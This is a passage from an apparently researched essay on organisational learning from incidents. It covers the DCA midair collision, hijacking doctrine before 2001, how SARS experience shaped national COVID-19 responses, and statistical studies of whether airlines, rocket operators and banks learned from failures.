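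Controllers at the airport relied heavily on visual separation, in which a pilot who can see another aircraft takes responsibility for avoiding it. The helicopter's instructor told the controller twice that he had the jet in sight, but the cockpit recording suggests that his crew did not know they were about to hit it.

There had been many warnings before the midair collision near DCA. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) gave Congress the investigators' full analysis. In one reporting programme alone, pilots had filed 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport in less than five years. According to FlightGlobal, tracking data showed 15,214 encounters between October 2021 and December 2024, about 390 a month, in which a helicopter and an aeroplane were within one nautical mile of each other and 400 feet vertically.

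The total is less alarming than it sounds, because it amounts to about one encounter for every 60 commercial take-offs and landings, and the rules allowed pilots to pass this close if they could see each other. Other figures are harder to excuse. In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Price (2026) told the NTSB's board that aircraft came within 500 feet of each other more than once a week, and that 49% of helicopters on Route 4 flew above the height limit at least once.

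The airport's controllers had also identified the danger. After a military helicopter almost hit a regional jet in the same area in 2013, a group of them proposed moving or closing that part of Route 4. They repeated the proposal in later years, and members recalled getting no explanation of why senior managers had not adopted it. The group also asked the FAA to mark the danger spots on helicopter pilots' charts. The FAA refused because it reserved the term "hotspots" for places on the ground.

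The FAA's software for finding risky encounters produced 874 reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers classed none of them as a near collision, because they were mostly checking for rule violations. The Army's records contained no near misses there. When a helicopter set off a collision warning in an airliner, usually nobody told the helicopter's crew. One helicopter operator that did find out changed its procedures.

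NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) lists the FAA's failures first among the causes: it placed the helicopter route so close to the approach path, failed to review its routes and data, and failed to act on recommendations. The report also cites overreliance on visual separation, the helicopter crew's failure to avoid the jet, the controllers' workload and the Army's failure to teach pilots about altimeter errors. Fifty years earlier, when the FAA had far less data, the NTSB's report on TWA 514 had already criticised it for not responding to the people who used its system.

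Controllers were used to "making it work" in heavy traffic, and each safe night made visual separation look more reliable and the danger harder to see. Homendy calls this the normalisation of deviance, which Vaughan had seen at NASA. Alarms had also become less effective as warnings. The tower's conflict alert sounded during 18 of the controllers' radio messages in the half hour before the collision, and researchers have estimated that more than 80% of such alerts are a nuisance.

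The FAA took that part of Route 4 off its charts on 14 March 2025, about six weeks after the collision and twelve years after the near miss that had prompted the first proposal.

### Hijackings before 2001

Before 11 September 2001, airlines and the FAA had drawn on scores of hijackings since the 1960s to develop the Common Strategy, under which crews were supposed to do what hijackers asked, land safely and leave the rest to the police or the military. The 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that the strategy was based on the assumption that hijackers had negotiable demands, such as asylum or the release of prisoners. According to the FAA, longer hijackings were more likely to end peacefully. The strategy was a sensible response to those earlier cases and probably saved lives, but it was no use against hijackers who meant to crash the planes.

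The FAA and the military had similarly assumed in their joint plan that a hijacked aircraft would be easy to find and that officials would have time to pass requests up two chains of command. A fighter would then follow the aircraft discreetly from five miles behind.

At least one earlier hijacking had suggested that hijackers might behave differently. In December 1994, hijackers seized an Air France jet in Algiers, and French officials came to believe that they planned to crash it in Paris. Commandos stormed the plane in Marseille. But American officials gave this one foiled plot little weight after decades in which hijackers had negotiated. They had also grown confident because nobody had hijacked an American airliner since 1986, and they worried more about bombs than hijackings.

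Passengers on United Airlines Flight 93 learned by phone what had happened to the other planes and attacked the hijackers about half an hour after the takeover. They abandoned the old lesson of cooperating with hijackers faster than any institution did. Airlines later fitted reinforced cockpit doors that pilots could lock from the inside, which also made it easier for a pilot to crash a plane deliberately. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked his captain out and flew into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

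### Landing every aircraft

That same morning in 2001, soon after 9:42, the FAA's national operations manager, Ben Sliney, ordered every aircraft over the United States to land at the nearest airport. Nobody had ever given that order before. About 4,500 aircraft were in the air, and air traffic controllers carried out the order without any accidents. The controllers' union, NATCA, says that 700 landed in the first four minutes and 2,800 in the first hour. The sky was clear of commercial and private flights by 12:16 p.m., according to *Shutting Down the Sky* (Dwyre, 2021).

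Everyday practice is the most likely explanation. Controllers routinely divert aircraft around storms and closed runways, and pilots know how to land at an airport they hadn't planned to use. Sliney was asking thousands of people to do a familiar job at once, with a clear goal. The weather was also excellent, and the same people might have struggled if thick cloud had covered half the country.

Cooperation between the FAA and the military went badly on 11 September 2001. The military had nine minutes' notice before the first plane hit and none before the other three crashed. Fighters took off from Virginia to chase American Airlines Flight 11, which had hit the World Trade Center more than 40 minutes earlier. Controllers in Cleveland asked about military help with Flight 93 about 27 minutes before it crashed, but FAA headquarters never requested it. Routine skill was enough when controllers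 could break an emergency down into routine landings, but it did not help officials who had to improvise with another organisation.

### The five tests

The near misses at Dulles, on the flight from Bali and over the Potomac shared most of their causes with the crashes that followed. Earlier hijackings had much less in common with the attacks of 2001. Hijackers, unlike terrain, can study the defences and plan around them, so past incidents are a poorer guide to deliberate attacks than to accidents.

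Aviation corrects faults faster when the remedy is a new part or a clearer chart than when it is expensive or reduces traffic. The NTSB had asked the FAA to require air-tour operators in busy areas to carry equipment that receives the positions of nearby aircraft and warns pilots about them. The FAA replied in November 2024 that its existing rules were adequate. In the NTSB's simulation of the Washington collision, such equipment would have warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before impact. The crew's actual warning came 19 seconds before impact and did not indicate where to look.

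Airlines carry roughly ten times as many passengers as in the early 1970s, but the risk of death per boarding has fallen 39-fold, so yearly deaths have fallen by about three-quarters. At Reagan airport, however, the NTSB found that growing traffic and an unsustainable rate of arrivals had reduced safety over time.

ASRS has lasted 50 years, partly because pilots have a personal reason to keep using it. When no group has a personal reason to maintain a precaution, it can lapse unnoticed. In 2023 the Reagan tower stopped requiring supervisors to record why they had put one controller in charge of both helicopters and aeroplanes. One controller was handling both on the night of the collision. Investigators also found no evidence that the FAA had done the annual reviews of helicopter routes that its own rules required.

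The damage from a single plane crash is limited. The deadliest aviation accident, a runway collision between two jumbo jets at Tenerife in 1977, killed 583 people. After any crash, investigators can look for the cause, and airlines make nearly 40 million flights a year on which to test the remedy. Aviation is therefore good evidence about preventing repeated accidents, but despite its safety record, it is poor evidence about surviving a catastrophe that strikes everywhere at once. The landings of 2001 are the main exception. Interference with satellite navigation could become another test, since IATA says that reports of false GPS signals almost tripled between 2023 and 2025. Crews have mostly coped by switching to other instruments, but nobody knows how well controllers would manage if hundreds of aircraft lost their positions at once in bad weather.

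## SARS and COVID-19: a comparison between countries

Governments rarely get a full test of their defences against an epidemic, whereas airlines can test a safety measure on millions of flights. In early 2020, COVID-19 tested nearly every government within a few months. Some had dealt with SARS, which is caused by a related virus, 17 years earlier.

Which places SARS hit depended partly on chance. In February 2003 a doctor from Guangdong, the Chinese province where the disease began, stayed at the Metropole Hotel in Hong Kong and infected more than a dozen people. Some of them travelled on to Toronto, Singapore and Hanoi and started outbreaks there. If they had flown to Sydney and Los Angeles instead, other governments would have faced those outbreaks. This makes SARS the nearest thing to a natural experiment on preparedness, in which events rather than researchers determine which places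 are exposed. But exposure was not fully random, and a shock like SARS can't show whether routine incidents prepare institutions.

### What the affected places built

Taiwan's central and local governments did not coordinate their efforts against SARS, and some hospitals were badly prepared, according to *How the lessons of previous epidemics helped successful countries fight covid-19* by Chua, Al Knawy and colleagues. Afterwards the government reorganised its disease control agency and recruited specialists. It also changed the law so that a single command centre could direct ministries, companies and supplies in an epidemic. The centre opened on 20 January 2020, a day before Taiwan confirmed its first case of COVID-19. It tightened the borders, banned exports of protective equipment and put travellers in quarantine hotels. Taiwan recorded seven deaths from COVID-19 in 2020.

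After SARS killed 299 people there, Hong Kong set up a clear chain of command, moved all health protection into one agency and spent heavily on research. Its people also remembered SARS. *Building Resilience through a whole-of-society approach* (Sagara, Stables and Baehr, 2022) describes how citizens' groups pressed a hesitant government to close the border with mainland China. This happened only months after huge protests against the same government.

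Singapore introduced a five-colour alert system, linked its laboratory and hospital data, and rehearsed outbreaks in its public hospitals. It stockpiled up to six months of protective equipment and essential medicines. In 2019 it opened a 330-bed centre for infectious diseases, because it had lacked suitable wards during SARS.

South Korea had only three SARS cases in 2003 and no deaths. Its lesson came in 2015, from an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus. That May, a man came home from the Middle East with the virus and visited several hospitals before doctors diagnosed him. One later patient infected about 80 people at a leading hospital in Seoul, and the government refused for more than two weeks to name the hospitals involved. In all, 186 people fell ill and 38 died.

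Parliament then let health officials trace patients through phone and payment records and required them to publish where patients had been. Regulators gained the power to approve tests quickly in an emergency. In December 2019 the disease control agency rehearsed an outbreak of an unknown pneumonia brought from China. On 27 January 2020, with four confirmed cases in the country, officials asked companies to make tests for the new virus and approved the first one eight days later. South Korea contained a large outbreak that spring without a national lockdown. Its failure against MERS does seem to have prepared it for COVID-19, although keeping SARS to three cases had not prepared it for MERS.

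Research on MERS also helped people far from where the disease struck. Researchers had already tested a MERS vaccine on volunteers in Britain and Saudi Arabia, which sped up trials of the Oxford COVID-19 vaccine.

These accounts show that the reforms happened and that officials used them, but they are weaker evidence that the reforms caused the better outcomes. Most contributors to Chua and colleagues' article were writing in March 2021 about their own health systems, and the editors had picked places, including Hong Kong, that had done well up to then.

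### The search data and the lockdowns

Ru and colleagues provide the main statistical test. Of the 28 places in their study that had SARS cases, only ten had SARS deaths: Hong Kong, Canada, Taiwan, Singapore, Vietnam, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand, France and South Africa.

The first measure was attention, based on Google searches. Google scores each place by the share of its searches that contain a given word, and the place with the largest share gets 100. In the last 12 days of January 2020, the average score for "SARS" was 2.6. Places with past SARS cases scored about 6 points higher than comparable places without them, and places with past SARS deaths scored about 14 points higher than the rest. For "coronavirus", the average was 9.2 and the gaps were about 11 and 17 points. In places without SARS experience, interest rose mainly in March.

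They also measured how governments reacted as cases rose at home. They followed 142 countries until 10 May 2020 and recorded when each adopted the strictest version of six measures. Each figure in the table, calculated from their estimates, is the factor by which a government's daily chance of adopting a measure was multiplied when its case count grew about 2.7-fold.

| Measure | Countries without SARS deaths | Countries with SARS deaths |
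|---|---|---|
| Closing all schools | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| Closing all but essential workplaces | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| Cancelling public events | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Restricting gatherings of ten or more | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Restricting movement within the country | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Closing the borders | 1.2 | 2.1 |

Governments of countries that had SARS deaths reacted more sharply on all six measures. The working paper also reports that the effect was 65% to 195% stronger, depending on the measure, but these percentages are hard to interpret because they come from dividing one ratio by another. The estimates also leave out any difference between the two groups when cases were still very low, so they are better evidence of a sharper reaction than of an earlier one. Strictness is also an imperfect measure of preparation. Taiwan, for example, did not close its workplaces that spring because it had kept the virus out.

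In the introduction to their working paper, Ru and colleagues write that after 11 March, when the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, cases per person were 59.2% higher and mortality was 24.6% higher in places without SARS deaths. Later in the paper, they write that both were lower by those percentages in places with SARS deaths. These claims are different, because if cases were 59.2% lower in places with SARS deaths, they were about 145% higher in places without them.

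Both versions use raw two-month averages, unadjusted for age, wealth or testing. "Mortality" means deaths divided by confirmed cases, so a country could lower it by testing more people with mild symptoms. The abstract of the version published in 2021 no longer mentions cases or deaths. It keeps the findings on attention and government action, and adds that people in countries with SARS experience followed distancing rules more closely and that share prices there fell further when people searched more. The claims about behaviour are therefore more credible than the claim about lives saved.

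### Ten places and their neighbours

The main weakness is the small number of places with SARS deaths. Hong Kong, Canada, Taiwan and Singapore had 412 of the 425 deaths outside mainland China, yet France, with one death, counts the same as Hong Kong. Ru and colleagues found similar results after leaving out Asia, but the only remaining places with SARS deaths were Canada, France and South Africa. South Africa locked down early, but its long struggles with HIV and tuberculosis are a likelier reason than a single death from SARS.

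Geography is harder to rule out as an explanation. Taiwan and Singapore are islands, and Hong Kong controls its own border. New Zealand had one SARS case and no SARS deaths in 2003, but it also closed its borders and had only 25 COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2020. Its pandemic plan was written for influenza, and officials dropped much of it in March 2020.

Japan's results are even harder to explain by experience with SARS. It had no SARS outbreak and has the world's oldest population. By October 2022 it had reported 357 COVID-19 deaths per million people, according to Sagara and colleagues, compared with 297 in Singapore, 467 in Taiwan and more than 3,000 in the United States and Britain. Many Japanese people wore masks in winter long before 2020, and something in the region's habits or health systems probably protected people whether or not SARS had reached their country.

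Two later studies appear to disagree about whether experience with SARS helped countries handle COVID-19. The first, *The determinants of COVID-19 morbidity and mortality across countries* (Chang, Chang and colleagues, 2022), compared up to 99 countries week by week through 2020 and controlled for about 20 other characteristics. Countries with more SARS cases in 2003 had fewer COVID-19 cases and deaths. An increase of one standard deviation in SARS experience went with roughly 30% fewer of each. SARS experience ranked third among the factors explaining differences in cases, after population and tourism. But the sample seems to include mainland China, which had most of the world's SARS cases and reported few COVID-19 cases for its size, so China alone may account for much of the result. In the same study, happier countries had more deaths, which suggests that some of the factors stand in for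 other differences between regions.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Why were some countries more successful than others in curbing early COVID-19*, looked at combinations of conditions in 80 countries. They measured success by years of life lost by early January 2021, which gives more weight to deaths of younger people. Past epidemic experience was not necessary for a good result, since Japan and Croatia did well without it by acting quickly. Nor was it sufficient, since Britain, Spain and Sweden had it but acted late and did badly.

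Much of the disagreement arises because the studies define experience differently. Chang and colleagues measured how many SARS cases a country had. Chen and colleagues counted any country that had cases of SARS, MERS, Zika or Ebola, more than half their sample. That includes Britain, which had four SARS cases, and Chile, which had Zika, a disease spread mainly by mosquitoes. A handful of imported cases, or an epidemic of a very different disease, would probably teach a government little about COVID-19. Together, the two studies suggest that experience of a severe outbreak of a similar disease helps, but that mere contact with an epidemic does not.

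### Canada and mainland China

Canada had 251 SARS cases and 43 deaths, more than anywhere else outside Asia, and created a national public health agency in response. Yet the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada's Public Health Agency could have been better prepared for a pandemic* (2021) found that the agency had not finished testing or updating its plans, and that it kept rating the risk from COVID-19 as low while cases grew. Its early-warning network, which had picked up signs of SARS in 2002, issued no alert about COVID-19. Problems with sharing health data between the agency and the provinces had come up repeatedly for more than two decades, beginning before SARS, and were still unresolved.

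Canada still had a much lower COVID-19 death rate than the United States, and David Naylor, who led the national review of SARS, credited the lessons of 2003. The evidence from the provinces is more mixed. All of Canada's SARS deaths were in Ontario. In the first wave of COVID-19, Ontario's death rate was several times higher than that of British Columbia, which had only a few SARS cases, but far lower than that of Quebec, which SARS had barely affected.

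Mainland China learned the technical lessons of SARS much better than the political ones. After 2003 it built an online system that let hospitals report suspicious cases directly to the national disease control centre. Its scientists took more than four months to identify the cause of SARS but less than two weeks to identify the virus that causes COVID-19, according to Huang's *China's Public Health Response to the COVID-19 Outbreak*. *Appraisal of China's Response to the Outbreak of COVID-19* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) counted the days from the first known illness to each official step.

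| Step | SARS | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| National authorities or Wuhan tell the public | 138 | 23 |
| China notifies the World Health Organization | 87 | 26 |
| Scientists have a rapid test | 151 | 27 |
| Officials issue guidance on diagnosis and treatment | 149 | 38 |
| Nationwide isolation of cases begins | 143 | 43 |

The first row makes the response to COVID-19 look better than it was. The notice of 31 December 2019 called the disease preventable and controllable, and said investigators had found no clear evidence that it spread between people.

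The reporting system failed because local officials still decided what to put into it. According to Huang, they set such strict criteria that hospitals could not report most suspected cases. One criterion was a link to a particular seafood market. On 9 January provincial officials reportedly deleted two cases that a hospital had entered, and the system then stopped working from 10 to 24 January. For much of that time, while the city and the province held their annual political meetings, Wuhan announced no new cases. Yet researchers in London estimated that 1,723 people there had symptoms by 12 January. Huang cites a study suggesting that strong measures two weeks earlier could have cut China's cases by 86%. The system's designers had meant it to bypass local officials, who had also hidden cases of SARS, but those officials kept their power and their reasons for hiding bad news.

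### Hong Kong in 2022

Hong Kong's defences against COVID-19 worked for two years. It had 12,631 confirmed cases in its first four waves, fewer than two per thousand people, according to Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023) in *Comparison of control and transmission of COVID-19 across epidemic waves*. Chong, Chan and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Changes in all-cause and cause-specific excess mortality* that total deaths in 2020 and 2021 were only about 1% above the number expected from earlier years.

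The Omicron variant, which spreads far more easily than earlier ones, spread from a Hong Kong quarantine hotel in January 2022. A woman probably caught it there near the end of a 21-day stay, then infected her husband, who infected a cleaner on a large housing estate. By 12 March, 3.73 people in every 100,000 were dying of COVID-19 each day, which *Lessons learned from the fifth wave of COVID-19 in Hong Kong* (Cheung, Chan and Jin, 2022) reports was the highest rate in the world, about ten times the American rate and 22 times Singapore's. Over the first five months of the year, deaths in Hong Kong were 42% above the expected number.

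Most of the dead were old and unvaccinated. Vaccines had been free for a year, but fewer than 20% of people over 80 had taken one by early February. That age group made up 5% of the population and 71% of the deaths. Unvaccinated people over 80 died at 6.6 times the rate of those the same age with at least two doses. If the whole gap was due to vaccines, vaccinating everyone over 80 would have prevented about half of all the deaths in the wave. The true figure is probably lower, because frail people were less likely to get vaccinated.

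Cheung and colleagues partly blame complacency after the earlier success. An 85-year-old who had never known anyone with COVID-19 could reasonably think the vaccine was the bigger risk. They also blame misinformation and the government's lack of a plan for vaccinating old people. Sagara and colleagues put more weight on distrust of the government after it suppressed the protests and introduced a national security law. Distrust probably mattered, but it can't be the whole explanation, because more than 60% of the same age group had taken the influenza vaccine.

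Singapore had also learned from SARS and contained the virus, apart from a huge outbreak in migrant workers' dormitories in 2020. In mid-2021 its government announced that it would stop trying to eliminate COVID-19 and would relax restrictions as vaccination rose. By March 2022, 94% of Singaporeans over 80 had received two doses of an mRNA vaccine or three of an older type. Singapore and Hong Kong had each recorded about a million cases by then, but Singapore had recorded 1,220 deaths in the whole pandemic, compared with Hong Kong's 6,356 in that wave alone. The death tolls differed because the two cities had used the period of containment differently.

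Containment still saved many lives in Hong Kong. Even after the disaster, the city had reported 1,288 deaths per million people, less than half the figure for Britain or the United States. Mainland China had nine months to learn from Hong Kong's example, but when it abandoned its controls in December 2022, only about 40% of its people over 80 had received a booster dose. Outside researchers estimate that more than a million people died.

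### The lesson of a mild pandemic

For most of Europe, the last major pandemic scare before COVID-19 was the influenza pandemic of 2009, which was much milder than governments had feared. Britain recorded 457 deaths, and an official review judged the response proportionate and effective. In 2011 the government adopted a new pandemic strategy, which was still in force in 2020.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its first report, in July 2024, that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The 2011 strategy assumed that the next pandemic would be influenza and that nobody could stop it spreading, so it focused mostly on coping with the sick and the dead. It paid too little attention to border controls, mass testing and contact tracing. British health officials had rehearsed a MERS outbreak in 2016, and their follow-up tasks included studying what had happened in South Korea. The inquiry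 found that governments had not acted properly on the lessons of such exercises.

French politicians drew a different lesson from the 2009 influenza pandemic. The government had ordered 94 million doses of vaccine, but only about 6 million people took it, and critics attacked the health minister for wasting money. The state also had more than 1.5 billion masks stockpiled at the time. Over the following decade, officials made hospitals responsible for their own high-grade masks, let much of the national stock expire and ordered few replacements. By early 2020, the state had about 117 million surgical masks for adults and no usable reserve of high-grade ones.

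Singapore, Taiwan and Hong Kong went through the 2009 pandemic too. Singapore treated it as a rehearsal, setting up another taskforce and a new network of clinics for respiratory patients. SARS had already convinced its officials that the next virus could be much worse. In France, which had no similar experience of SARS, the 2009 pandemic made preparation look like an expensive mistake.

### Could experts tell who was prepared?

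In October 2019, two months before the first reports from Wuhan, a group of American and British organisations published the Global Health Security Index. It scored 195 countries on their plans, laws, laboratories and health systems. The United States came first and Britain second, while Singapore came 24th and New Zealand 35th.

Early studies found that countries' preparedness scores predicted little, or even that better-scoring countries had more deaths. That comparison is misleading because high-scoring countries tend to be rich, with older populations and better records of deaths. Ledesma and colleagues (2023) corrected for both problems by using age-adjusted estimates of excess deaths, and found that countries with higher scores had lower death rates. Some members of the team had worked on the index, however. A larger study in *The Lancet* in 2022 adjusted for age and other factors in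 177 countries and found no meaningful link between the main preparedness scores and infection or fatality rates. People's trust in their government and in one another predicted infections better.

The index probably measured something real, but not enough to predict which countries would do well. It was much easier to check whether a country had a plan than to judge whether a president would follow it or a local official would report an embarrassing case.

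### The five tests

SARS and COVID-19 are caused by similar viruses but spread differently. People with COVID-19 are often most infectious just before or as their symptoms begin, and many never feel very ill, so isolating only the visibly sick, which had worked against SARS, was not enough. Sagara and colleagues think the United States and much of Europe went wrong partly because they expected COVID-19 to be as manageable as SARS or Ebola. Command centres, quarantine and stocks of masks helped against both diseases, and governments could benefit from them without knowing in advance how the next virus would spread.

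Efforts to fix weaknesses exposed by earlier outbreaks went furthest in Taiwan and South Korea, where new laws gave someone clear authority. They stalled in Wuhan, where they depended on officials reporting against their own interests, and in Canada, where they depended on provinces agreeing to share data.

Every country was more exposed to infection carried by travellers in 2020 than during SARS in 2003. Airlines carried about 4.5 billion passengers in 2019, up from about 1.7 billion in 2003, and five million people left Wuhan before the lockdown. Hong Kong was also vulnerable because it had contained the virus successfully. Fewer than 1% of its people had caught it before 2022, so unvaccinated people had almost no immunity when Omicron arrived.

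Emergency arrangements were easiest to maintain when people also used them between emergencies. Singapore's network of outbreak clinics also treated patients during spells of smoke pollution, and its government set up similar taskforces for influenza in 2009, Zika in 2016 and COVID-19. Stockpiles were less well maintained. After SARS, Ontario bought about 55 million high-grade masks, but it let them expire and destroyed most of them.

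Hong Kong is the clearest example of methods that worked for a small number of cases but failed for a large one. Its officials had put every confirmed case in hospital and traced each patient's contacts, which worked well for a few dozen cases a day. In early 2022 they kept patients in hospital until very sensitive tests came back negative, partly to meet mainland China's conditions for reopening the border, so people who were no longer ill filled beds that others needed. Thousands queued for hours to get tested, which gave the virus more chances to spread, and then waited three to seven days for a result, by which time many were no longer infectious. Officials suspended contact tracing on 6 February, weeks before the peak. The virus eventually infected 69% of Hong Kong's care home residents and killed 8% of them.

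## Company records: did firms learn from their incidents?

The comparison of countries after SARS uses only one earlier outbreak and ten places with deaths. Much larger samples are available for airlines, banks and rocket operators, with records of accidents and losses from hundreds of firms. These records suggest that firms often improve after accidents but seldom after near misses that did not look dangerous. However, part of the evidence for learning comes from a statistical method that can show apparent learning even in random numbers.

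### How the studies work

Researchers follow many firms over time and test whether a firm's past accidents or losses predict its later ones. They control for size and exposure, for instance by counting accidents per 100,000 departures. If one of two otherwise similar airlines had more accidents in the past but has fewer later, it may have learned from the earlier ones.

Comparing incident counts without accounting for exposure can reverse the result. Over one month, equipment at four American airports recorded every time two aircraft on the ground came within three seconds of a possible collision. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* gives 21 cases at Atlanta and 6 at Minneapolis–St Paul. But aircraft met far more often at Atlanta, so its rate was about 8 per 100,000 encounters, compared with about 9 at Minneapolis–St Paul. The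 article also says these cases were 31% more frequent at Atlanta, which doesn't match its own counts. Memphis had only 5 cases but a rate of about 30, which could mean either that it was more dangerous or that its staff were better at moving aircraft close together.

Some firms are also permanently riskier than others. An airline that flies old planes through bad weather will have many accidents both early and late in the study period, which can hide anything it learned in between. Researchers can partly solve this by comparing each airline with its own record in other years. That does not help if the airline's willingness to report incidents changes. Suppose new managers encourage staff to report near misses and also buy better equipment. Reports will rise and accidents will fall, and researchers will wrongly attribute to the near misses an improvement that came from the equipment.

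A drop in accidents after a bad year can also be due to luck rather than learning. An airline that averages one accident a year and has four one year will probably have about one the next, even if nobody changes anything.

### Obvious and less obvious dangers

*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) studied American airlines from 1990 to 2007. It compared each airline with itself over time, using a fixed-effects Poisson regression, which is suited to counts of rare events. Airlines became safer after their own accidents, after other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was plain, but not after other near misses.

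Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren’t Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016) lists fire on board and ice on the wings, both of which had caused accidents before, among the obvious dangers. The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline 'near misses' could improve safety* gives examples of events that airlines did not learn from, including a crew member becoming incapacitated, faulty cockpit displays, poor handling while slowing down after landing, and false alarms.

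The difference may exist because airlines ignored the less obvious events, or because those events had little to do with accidents. If false alarms rarely lead to accidents, for example, an airline could eliminate them all without becoming much safer.

Madsen and colleagues favour the first explanation. They point to Southwest Airlines Flight 1455, which landed too fast at Burbank, California, on 5 March 2000. It broke through a metal fence at the end of the runway, crossed a street and stopped near a petrol station. The landing would probably have ended safely on a longer runway. The pilots had used a steep, fast approach that had worked before, and the airline had missed that warning.

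An airline would find it hard to follow up every such warning, though. Madsen says crews make at least one potentially hazardous error on 68% of commercial flights. An airline with 1,000 flights a day would therefore have 680 flights to look into every day, and very few of the errors would have led to an accident.

Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai had earlier found a similar pattern in rocket launches. They studied more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. Organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later, but they learned little from near misses and small failures. After a year, they retained 89% of what they had learned from a failure and only 34% of what they had learned from a success.

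The space shuttle is the clearest example of an organization learning more from a disaster than from a smaller incident. In 2002 a piece of foam insulation broke off and damaged one of Atlantis's booster rockets, but the mission succeeded and NASA investigated very little. In January 2003 foam broke off Columbia, and the damage destroyed the shuttle and killed its crew of seven. Investigators then held more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes. In University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), Desai said NASA reacted differently because it had counted the Atlantis flight as a success.

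*Analysis of the Causes and Consequences of Launch Failures* (Todd, Feast and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than 5% of orbital launches still fail and that this rate has not improved significantly in fifty years. This can be true even if launch operators learned a lot from failure, because new companies and new rockets keep entering the industry and may have to learn many of the same lessons again.

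### Learning that appears in random data

The launch study may also have overstated how much organisations learned. In *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, Bennett and Snyder (2017) noted that statistical studies usually found that organisations learned from failure, while researchers who spent time inside organisations usually found that they did not. They suspected that the statistics were at fault, so they tested a common method that uses the numbers of past successes and failures to predict whether the next attempt will fail. They applied it to simulated sets of 1,000 attempts in which every attempt had a 1% chance of failure whatever had happened before, so no learning took place. The method still showed statistically significant learning from failure far more often than it should have.

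This happens because each failure ends a group of attempts that have the same number of failures before them. The first group runs up to and including the first failure, the second from there up to and including the second failure, and so on. Every group except possibly the last is therefore a run of successes that ends in a single failure. Within a group, failure always comes when the number of past successes is highest, so the method links past successes to a higher chance of failure. To fit the data as a whole, it must then link past failures to a lower chance of failure, which looks like learning. A second problem, in how the method tests for significance, makes such false results look more certain.

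Bennett and Snyder also tried the method on American liver transplants, counting a transplant as a failure if the patient died within a day. The method showed learning in the real records, but twice as much when they assigned the deaths at random. They then used a more reliable test, based only on whether the previous transplant at the same hospital had failed. After a failure, the next patient's risk of dying within a day was about two-thirds higher than the usual 1.2%, though the estimate was imprecise. If hospitals had learned quickly from the death, the risk should have fallen. Some hospitals may have been going through a bad period, and one operation allows very little time to learn.

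Bennett and Snyder list the launch study among those that used a similar method, but they do not claim to refute it, because its other adjustments may have reduced the problem. The judges who gave their paper a prize wrote that, unless the flaw is fixed, case studies are more informative here than large samples (Academy of Management, *Strategy Science Best Paper Award 2026*, 2026).

The flaw makes organisations appear to learn when they have not, but only from the kind of failure that the researchers are trying to predict. It could therefore exaggerate how much more organisations learn from failures than from near misses. The most credible finding in the study by Madsen and colleagues is that airlines learned from some kinds of near miss and not from others. The flaw is much less likely to explain that difference, because neither kind is an accident.

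### Varied causes

Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, asked whether it matters what an airline's past accidents had in common. They collected 1,346 accidents and serious incidents at 310 American airlines between 1983 and 1997 and sorted the causes into 23 categories, such as pilot error and maintenance error. They then scored how varied each airline's causes had been over the previous three years, giving recent years more weight. Before this weighting, an airline with four pilot errors would score 0, and one with four different causes would score 1.39. (The score is −Σ p ln p, where p is each category's share of the causes.)

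Airlines whose past accidents and incidents had more varied causes had fewer accidents and incidents later. The average was about 4 per 100,000 departures. Haunschild and Sullivan estimated that an airline whose causes were one standard deviation more varied than average, a typical difference, had 1.66 fewer. When they measured the variety of causes within single events instead, the reduction was 0.88. A typical increase in the number of past events went with a reduction of only about 0.2.

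One airline executive gave an example of how a variety of accidents might help a company learn. Within a year, a pilot at his airline had an accident after taking off without de-icing the plane, and a maintenance crew forgot to replace covers on the engines, so both engines lost oil in flight. The airline could have blamed the pilot and the mechanics separately, but when its managers considered the two accidents together, they saw that everyone had been hurrying because the company cared so much about leaving on time.

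The rest of the results fit this explanation fairly well. Airlines whose earlier events were more varied went on to have fewer errors by pilots, mechanics, ground crew and flight attendants, but no fewer equipment faults. Repeated events with the same cause did not generally make that cause rarer, except when each event had only one cause and there was less to work out.

Their study counts events over three years instead of over an airline's whole history, so it is less exposed to the flaw that Bennett and Snyder found, though they still list it as a weakness. It is also hard to separate the effects of the number of events from those of the variety of their causes, because the two were closely correlated (0.82). Airlines may have hidden some incidents, but accidents are hard to hide, and the result held for accidents alone.

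The effect of variety was also missing at the 12 largest airlines. These airlines improved as the whole industry gained experience, which could mean that they learned from other airlines, bought better technology or had to follow stricter rules. Most of the events in the study were minor, with an average severity of about 1.4 on a scale from 1 to 4, where 4 includes deaths. The study therefore shows how airlines reduced ordinary accidents and incidents, but provides little evidence about disasters.

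### Banks in 1998 and 2008

The bank study by Fahlenbrach and colleagues does cover a catastrophe, the financial crisis of 2007–2008. They tested two rival hypotheses on a sample of 347 banks. If banks learn, those that suffered most in 1998 should have changed how they operated and done better than others in 2007–2008. Under the business model hypothesis, a bank's weakness is part of how it makes money, so the bank will probably keep it and suffer again. It was also possible that every crisis is different, in which case a bank's performance in 1998 would not predict its performance in 2007–2008.

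They measured each bank's loss in 1998 by the fall in its share price from 3 August to its lowest point that year. The average fall was 26%. For each percentage point a bank lost in 1998, it lost an extra 0.66 points a year between July 2007 and December 2008. By the end of 2009, 26 of the banks (7.5%) had failed. A bank whose 1998 return was one standard deviation (12.5 points) worse was 5 percentage points more likely to fail. These results support the business model hypothesis.

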